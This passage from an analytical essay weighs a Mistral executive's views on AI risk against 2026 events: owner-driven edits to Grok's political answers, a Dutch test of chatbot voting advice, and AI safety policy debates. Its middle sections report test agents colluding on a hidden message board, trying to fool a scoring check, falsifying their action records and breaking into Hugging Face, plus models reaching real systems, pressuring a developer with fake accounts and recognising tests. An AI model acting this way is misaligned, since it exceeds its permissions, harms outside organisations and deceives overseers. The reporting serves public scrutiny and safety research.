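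Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused politicians there of pushing for genocide against white people. That makes it natural to suspect him, but it doesn't show that he ordered the edit. If xAI's explanations are true, the episodes are still disturbing, because twice in three months somebody without authority changed the political answers of a chatbot with a mass audience. Mensch worries about control by owners, but anyone who can edit a chatbot's instructions can also have this kind of control.

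The company itself, not a rogue employee, made the July changes. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the company instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The company also instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect".

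The New York Times measured the effect of such edits, as summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. This is a good method because if the underlying model stays the same, any difference in the answers must come from the prompt or chance. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025).

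Some edits followed Musk's own complaints, so this is the clearest documented case of what Mensch fears, an owner's opinions shaping the answers of a popular chatbot. But Musk had poor control over the results. He presumably didn't want a third of the answers to move left, and xAI had to withdraw some changes after Grok produced extreme or offensive statements. According to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*, later edits moved Grok back closer to neutral.

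When users asked Grok 4, which xAI released that month, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or with Musk, and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, a chatbot can favour its owner's views without being told to, and an audit would have trouble distinguishing this from deliberate steering.

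### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots and found large biases that were probably unintended. It published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election.

The authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*. It then compared the advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that match voters to parties using about 30 policy questions.

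In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) put the figure above 80% for one chatbot, which it did not name. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reported that the PVV received about 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. Fifteen parties sat in the outgoing parliament, so an accurate adviser given equal numbers of profiles for each would have chosen one of any given two parties only about 13% of the time.

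The chatbots named the centrist D66 and the centre-right VVD much less often, and almost never suggested the Christian democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched one of those parties exactly. Party size did not fully explain the recommendations, because the chatbots suggested JA21, a small and fairly new right-wing party, surprisingly often.

The authority said the bias was not deliberate, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thought that a model given a left-wing or right-wing profile picks the party that looks like a safe choice for that side. He also said that neither the authority nor journalists could work out why a chatbot gave a particular answer, so his explanation is partly a guess. It is a good guess, because forecasters expected the two favoured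 parties to win the most seats. The parties were also bitter opponents, so an owner who wanted to help one had no reason to help the other.

The influence claim requires chatbots to push voters mostly in one direction. The Dutch errors largely cancelled out between left and right, but they still favoured two well-known parties at the expense of the centre and small parties, so an unplanned bias could change how many seats each party gets.

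The problem persisted at the municipal elections of March 2026. The authority tested five models, now including Claude, and less than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to the company blog Beeble, although such parties often dominate Dutch municipal politics. A minister also told parliament about keus.nl, a voting aid that another organisation had built on Claude. Its answers remained unreliable even under very strict instructions, according to Tweede Kamer (2026). It is evidently easier to change a chatbot's answers with instructions than to make them accurate.

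### Whether a chatbot has decided an election

None of these surveys or tests shows that a chatbot decided an election. To show that, a researcher would need to know who asked a chatbot, what it answered and how those people would otherwise have voted. Companies hold the conversation records, and the ballot is secret. Luettgau and colleagues call field data linking chatbot use to people's attitudes and behaviour "extremely sparse".

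The Dutch result is a rough check on the chatbots' influence. D66, which the chatbots seldom recommended, came first. The CDA, which they almost never recommended, rose from 5 seats to 18, while both of the parties they favoured lost seats. The chatbots may have saved those two parties some votes, but too few to outweigh the rest of the campaign.

In the British survey, 47% of those who had used chatbots for political information said this had influenced their perspective. Of those who said so, 63% reported a liberal influence and 37% a conservative one. These reports are difficult to interpret because people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and reading a newspaper might have had the same effect.

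Luettgau and colleagues assigned 1,147 people to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. Both also moved towards progressive views to the same extent, so someone who surveyed only the chatbot users might have blamed the chatbots for a change that search engines also produced.

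In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o instructed to persuade them had no more effect on their beliefs than the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots moved opinions by several points. The task may explain the difference, because these participants were looking up facts for themselves, and the researchers mainly measured whether they could tell true statements from false ones. The trials included no chatbot known for a strong political slant, and the researchers, one of whom worked at Anthropic, acknowledge that such a chatbot could have had larger effects. The result is reassuring about ordinary use of ordinary chatbots, but it is weak evidence about what a determined owner could do.

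### Does the ownership claim fit OpenAI and Anthropic?

The claim fits all of these companies in the sense that each can shape its chatbot's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral can choose training data, rate answers, rewrite system prompts and select sources, just as xAI can.

The only evidence of an owner's politics shaping a chatbot's answers concerns xAI. Musk warns of extreme risks and signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, so he belongs to the group that Mensch described. But Mensch was asked in New Delhi about Altman and Amodei, and the Grok episodes implicate neither of them. Their companies train their chatbots to stay out of voting decisions, which is roughly what the Dutch authority asked all providers to do.

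Their clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. People caught xAI because it steered Grok through the system prompt, the most visible of the four methods, and did so crudely enough for ordinary users to notice. A company that made its chatbot slightly biased towards one party by training it on rated answers would leave no written instruction for anyone to find. Repeated outside testing might detect the bias, but the company could attribute it to the training data, possibly correctly.

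Mensch's claim is therefore well supported if he means that a few companies hold a power that voters cannot properly inspect. Whether a company uses that power seems to depend little on its chief executive's opinion of superintelligence, and more on whether its owner wants to intervene in politics and whether anyone inside the company can refuse.

### Open weights as a remedy

Mensch's answer to this concentration of power is open weights, which his own company sells services around. They would help in some ways, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's system prompt and connect it to search sources they choose. The copy stays the same, so researchers can test it for months and publish results that still apply. If many organisations run their own versions, no single edit changes the answers everyone gets.

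Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how the developer chose the training data or rated the answers. A political slant from either source stays in the model, and anything built on the model will have the same slant unless further training removes it. Most people will never run a model themselves. They use an app, and the company behind the app writes the system prompt whether or not the weights are public. xAI published the weights of an early Grok model in 2024, but that did not prevent the edits of 2025. Le Chat was among the four chatbots in the Dutch test, and the authority's warning covered it too.

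Open weights also let propagandists adapt a model for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues adapted a small version of Llama this way. But similar models are already public, so one more release adds little to what a propagandist can do.

Open weights protect voters less than Mensch suggests, because the power he fears comes from owning a chatbot service that millions of people use, and a company can release its model's weights and still own the service. Requiring large chatbot companies to publish their system prompts, with a record of every change, would protect voters more directly. Users caught the February edit to Grok because they could read its instructions, which did not require access to the weights.

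## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the science-fiction claim

Mensch ranked influence over voters above the extreme risks because, in February 2026, he considered those risks "still science fiction". Five months later, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's servers against their operators' wishes, and several smaller incidents came to light around the same time. None came close to killing everyone. How much they count against Mensch's view depends on how many of the steps to such a catastrophe they included.

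### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

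*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the week of 7 to 13 July from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The paper's claims about what an agent believed or intended rely on this written reasoning, which may not fully explain what caused the behaviour.

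OpenAI was running a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code as proof that it had got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents had impossible tasks because the test's developers had mistakenly included weaknesses that nobody could use in the required way.

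On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks started an unauthorised message board. More than 50 others found it within a few hours. One of them wrote, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without doing the task. They held back from submitting it because they thought the scoring program would also check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, and they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the code and passed.

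One agent did much of the organising and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents with little working time left and persuaded them to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but useful to the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to access data on the platform, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, and by the afternoon they were moving through Hugging Face's internal systems. About 700 took part. Many of the agents' runs ended early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

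OpenAI has said that agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The outside investigators did not examine either of these activities. OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, 2026, *X-Risk Weekly*).

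### Why the agents joined

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, writes that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for access that the whole group could use. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

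Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. This proportion is more worrying than the total of 700. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but most of the others had probably never found it, and nothing suggests that they had refused to join. The agents that did find it were not typical, though, because they usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat.

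Many agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 20% of those in the transcripts showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of it. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they could have missed better ones. According to Greenblatt, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and rarely seemed to want to deceive people. He gives a typical example of the most serious cases, in which an agent proposed a malicious change to a piece of software and gave the change a misleading description.

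The investigation has some weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the sorting, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The other was an internal OpenAI model that they could not run themselves. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also admit that while editing the report, they kept in mind that a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These pressures would tend to make the published account milder, so they are not a reason to think the attack was less serious than it appears.

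### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases, all during tests of hacking ability. In August it found a fourth case, from January 2026. That incident had already happened when Mensch gave his interview, but Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

These four cases are weaker evidence of defiance than the July attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that accepted what it was told could attack a real company while trying to do what its operators had asked.

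Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so a rate of four in 481 million would be misleading. Anthropic also used Claude to review the remaining 9.2 million, and Anthropic's first, smaller search had missed the January incident.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence that Claude had the wrong goals. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retracted this. The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but does not show whether a well-behaved model would have stopped once there were signs that the systems were real.

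XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A configuration error is a less obvious explanation for this behaviour. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had become better at recognising tests. If the models were recognising tests, their good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

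According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had by then collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents defied their users, escaped from a test or fabricated results. In September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. Constantin reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, saying the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

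The cancellation is poor evidence of how dangerous the model was, since companies set their own standards, but it is better evidence of OpenAI's motives. A company that used safety talk purely as a diversion would have little reason to give up the revenue from a new model. However, the cancellation came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI also had its reputation to repair.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

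The July attack had several features that once appeared mainly in novels and AI safety papers. Many copies of a model found one another, divided the work, and attacked an outside organisation while writing that they should not do so. Amodei had predicted such unintended behaviour in his January essay, and a claim in February that it was science fiction would have been wrong by the summer.

The attack did not show that the agents could end humanity or were trying to. They were trying to get a passing score on a test. They were mistaken about how OpenAI scored it and kept working around a check that did not exist. They looked for a general method of beating the scoring program but never found one. Some crashed their own machines during experiments, and agents that had been cooperating sometimes came into conflict. Hugging Face also cut off their access to its systems. To threaten human survival,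 a group of agents would have to keep operating while governments and companies tried to stop it, and nothing in the investigation suggests that these agents could.

The agents' lack of any wish to harm people is less reassuring than their lack of ability. Most arguments for extinction risk assume that an AI will pursue some other goal and treat people as obstacles or resources, not that it will hate them. The agents attacked Hugging Face only because its servers might hold useful information. A much more capable system could do far more damage for an equally trivial reason. The investigation's scope did not include whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so that is unknown.

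A defender of Mensch can point out that people created most of the conditions for the attack. Unlike an ordinary chatbot user, OpenAI asked the agents to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, and failed to keep them apart. But developers will keep making such mistakes, and any safety plan that depends on perfect isolation is bad. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

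Cotra gave her personal view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last one people get. The second claim is a forecast about how quickly models will improve and whether the next group of agents will be easier or harder to catch. Someone who expects slow progress could accept everything in the investigation and still consider the attack a computer crime with unusual perpetrators.

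### How METR judged Anthropic's risk report

Risk assessments try to estimate what agents could do, beyond what they have already done. Anthropic published a 186-page assessment in August covering February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

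Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use without the company noticing, that the misaligned behaviour Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not discovered is very unlikely. If these claims are wrong, monitoring and other defences should still prevent many of the worst outcomes. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. This would weaken much of the argument at once, because a model that behaves differently when tested could hide both its abilities and its aims.

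METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

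METR called the review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to Anthropic's data. The review covers automated research, in which AI does the work of improving AI. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

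On a literal reading, the two reviews are the best evidence in Mensch's favour. He said in February that the extreme risks were still fiction, and in the autumn critical outside experts judged that a leading company's July models had been unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the reason they gave supports him much less. If people are safe mainly because models are not yet capable enough, each more capable model makes them less safe unless safeguards also improve. Altman and Amodei were warning about models a few years away, so a low risk rating for the July 2026 models doesn't contradict them.

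The ratings are also less exact than they sound. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "to put it generously, nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and they struggle to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing safety tests. This uncertainty counts against confident warnings, but also against confident dismissals such as "science fiction".

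### Biological weapons

Mensch was also answering a question about AI and biological weapons, where the science-fiction claim is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, came out in the same month as his interview. It noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It was also cautious about how much this help would matter, since people who want such weapons face practical obstacles that a chatbot can't remove.

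A developer that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, but Amodei went somewhat further in October. In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and that it had seen and blocked "potential attempts" to misuse its models for biological weapons. He was defending Anthropic's record and had a reason to stress the threat. The word "potential" also leaves open how serious the people involved were.

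In the August risk report, Anthropic admitted that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is. The gap concerned known weapons, not new ones. In his essay, Amodei had counted on such filters to stop users who get past a model's training.

None of this shows that an untrained person with a chatbot could cause a pandemic. But governments were preparing for biological attacks long before chatbots existed, which makes it harder to call this danger science fiction.

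### "A cover for the negligence"

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that the US debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as Constantin reported. He said companies need systems that can contain their agents, because agents with many tools are "very dynamic" and can do things "that you do not expect". He added that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents.

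Mensch could fairly say that this fits his view in February. He had called the extreme risks fiction, and an agent that breaks into a website is not an extreme risk. He has always attributed the danger to the people who build and own AI, and negligence is a human failing. Nothing in the CNBC remarks suggests that he now expects AI to threaten humanity.

Mensch's position has still changed. In February he said the real near-term risk was influence on how people think and vote. In September he described another near-term risk, agents that act unexpectedly and need containing, which comes from the behaviour of the systems themselves. That risk is closer to the first danger in Amodei's essay than to anything Mensch said in New Delhi. His description of it is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified new rules for them.

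The word "negligence" also creates a difficulty for Mensch. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen, so the accusation makes sense only if the harm is real. He can limit the accusation to ordinary hacking, but even then the people who warned about uncontrolled agents before July were describing a foreseeable danger, at least on a small scale, which makes it harder to dismiss all their warnings as a diversion.

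Negligence is a reasonable word for how OpenAI ran its test. OpenAI did not keep the agents isolated, and by its own account similar message boards had appeared in training two months earlier. Anthropic connected a hacking test to the internet by mistake and took months to notice one of the results. Mensch's claim is well supported if he means that some of the companies that talk most about safety have been careless.

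Mensch's claim that the safety debate is a cover for this carelessness is weaker. Amodei published his essay in January and Altman gave his speech in February, months before the Hugging Face attack, so neither could have been meant to excuse it. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, and Anthropic searched for further incidents and published what it found. A company that wanted to hide carelessness would probably have investigated and disclosed less.

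Mensch might reply that the talk works as a cover whatever its original purpose, because a security failure sounds less blameworthy when a company presents it as an early sign of superintelligence than when it admits that it set up a test badly. This point is serious and may apply to some of the publicity after July, but Anthropic's letter to Congress is evidence against it. In the letter, the company blamed its own incidents on a configuration error, although this made it look careless, and played down the more alarming idea that Claude had the wrong goals.

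### Mensch's later remarks and the debate with Hinton

On 8 October Mensch spoke to France Inter, which had also interviewed him in New Delhi. According to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026), he said that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American companies and that its new model, Large 4, could run "for hours and hours". Journal du Net also reported that he played down apocalyptic risks, so the events of the summer had evidently not changed his mind about extinction.

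The ability to work for a long time without supervision makes an agent useful to a business. It also helped make the July attack possible, since the agents needed days to organise it. If Mistral does catch up, it will have to deal with the same problem in its own models.

Mensch has openly acknowledged AI's hacking abilities in other settings. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks and find software weaknesses, and that Mistral's own models could find the same weaknesses as Anthropic's Mythos. But he drew a conclusion about ownership, urging the French army not to let Mythos scan its code because the army would then depend on an American supplier in a way that would be nearly impossible to reverse.

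Mensch also agreed to debate Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, at an event hosted by Ifri, a French research institute for international relations. Ifri's announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, lists the topics as the vulnerability of critical infrastructure, the balance of power among nations and the lack of tools for governing AI. It does not record what either man said.

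In November, Hinton took a gloomier public position than Mensch ever has. According to Loupia (2026), in *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, Hinton wondered whether humanity would have been better off without AI and predicted an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027, meaning a giant failure of the electricity supply or the banks. He wanted governments to check models before companies release them. Mensch could accept that such a failure is possible without changing his view of extinction risk, since he already says that agents do unexpected things and that companies have to contain them.

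## The September 2026 call to slow down and Mistral's refusal

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. An executive risks almost nothing by warning of extinction, but a company that slows down may lose customers and its lead. The actions of Anthropic and its competitors in the autumn of 2026 are therefore a better test of Mensch's claim about their motives than their statements in New Delhi.

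Amodei took up a phrase that employees had used first. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They wrote that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

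### Amodei's September proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

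Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators, such as METR, working permanently inside each frontier AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents, much as supervisors do inside some banks. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to make other frontier companies match it.

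Amodei also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so he asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, under which it would either mediate talks between the companies or narrowly permit them. Democratic governments would meanwhile try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

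Amodei wrote that a slowdown had made little sense when people suggested one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not propose to stop training models.

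*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Politicians in Washington were less interested. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

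### The European reaction

Mistral rejected the call within a week. "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position," it said in a statement to Reuters, accusing them of pushing for rules that would favour them over competitors. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral also said the risks had been clear for months. This complaint about the timing is reasonable, but it is odd from a company whose chief executive had called the extreme risks science fiction seven months earlier, though Mistral may have meant only the risk of hacking.

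Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, made the same accusation more bluntly. He said he could clearly see their self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss company that sells privacy software, called the American moves "totally self-serving".

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt who had no competing chatbot to sell, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. He objected to a procedure in which a handful of companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. He did not consider that genuine regulation.

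Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate was irrelevant for European firms because they had to catch up first. His argument is about Europe's interests and would be just as good if Amodei were sincere and right about the danger.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said it was time "to accelerate", but he endorsed the proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. His answer shows that people can judge the parts of Amodei's plan separately. Someone can suspect that the slowdown would protect the leading companies and still want outsiders to inspect them.

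### From diversion to "fear marketing"

Mistral's September statement echoed the charge of "fear marketing" that Mensch had made in June, rather than his February charge that warnings of existential risk were a diversion. According to franceinfo, he said in June that his American competitors' campaign served to "solidify monopolies".

In June, the American company Anthropic began promoting the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for more AI rules, to federal and state lawmakers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and complained that AI moved far too quickly for them.

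Amodei's offer to let evaluators into Anthropic's offices counts against the February charge, but not decisively, because they would look at safety practices and at whether models pursue unintended aims, and could do so without checking how Claude answers questions about an election. The June charge fits the companies' behaviour better, but a sincere company would also ask for regulation. Judging whether a company is sincere requires looking at how the rules would affect its competitors.

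### The November essay

Amodei proposed more detailed rules on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law for frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or government-licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would have to be present inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's release and even its training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

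The most unusual provision is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new and significantly more capable model to help build future ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI from designing its successors without any human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous, while leaving companies free to use AI for routine research.

He also opposed two provisions that would have helped Anthropic. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he said that obeying the new law should not protect an AI company from lawsuits over harm it had carelessly caused.

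Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it would try a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

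Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

### How a safety rule can protect the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Kersting had called the September one. His reason was the cost of compliance. If audits, security staff and evaluators cost every developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $500 million. A large company may therefore benefit from a costly rule if it hurts smaller competitors more.

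According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks said the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. This objection seems partly misdirected, because Amodei's law is about frontier models, and a bank that adapts a small model to sort its invoices isn't building one. Sacks would be right if Congress defined "frontier" loosely. His argument applies better to a company like Mistral, which is large enough to build frontier models but much smaller than its competitors. Even for Mistral, some of the burden isn't new. Constantin points out that since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing, security measures and incident reports for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

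Lawmakers can spare small companies by applying a rule only above some threshold. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked regulators to reduce the burden on companies not at the frontier. But a threshold can also protect leading companies, because a growing challenger reaches it just as it becomes a serious rival. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI company, told Reuters that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier.

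A threshold based on revenue, like those in California and New York, applies to companies that can afford to comply, but one based on a model's abilities could apply to a company that has just built its first frontier model and has not yet earned anything from it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would probably also demand more from developers who publish their weights, since they can't withdraw a model once it is released.

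A more familiar danger is that the antitrust waiver would let the leading companies agree to improve their products more slowly, so that they could all spend less on research without losing customers to one another. In most industries, such an agreement would be a cartel. Amodei argues that no company can safely slow down alone, because the others would overtake it. That may well be true, but the same is true of a cartel's members, and the two agreements look alike from outside. They differ in whether the delay prevents a serious harm, and the companies should not be the only ones to judge that.

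Kersting's criticism was therefore largely fair to the September essay, which relied on companies to work out standards among themselves until laws caught up. It was less fair to the November essay, which would have the government license the testers and decide which models to block.

Lescure's charge that the leaders want everyone behind them to slow down depends on the kind of limit. If a rule halved every company's speed, a company six months behind the leader would need a year to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have advanced in the meantime. If a rule instead stopped every company at a certain level of ability until it had proved its safeguards, the leader would have to wait there while the other company caught up.

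The September essay's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" could easily work in the first way and protect Anthropic. The thresholds in OpenAI's memo would work more like the second. The waiting period might too, because a company with a very strong unreleased model loses the most when it cannot use that model to build the next one. Mistral could keep using older models. But if lawmakers compared each new model with the same company's previous one, rather than with the best in the industry, Mistral would also have to wait.

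### Anthropic's leaked bill

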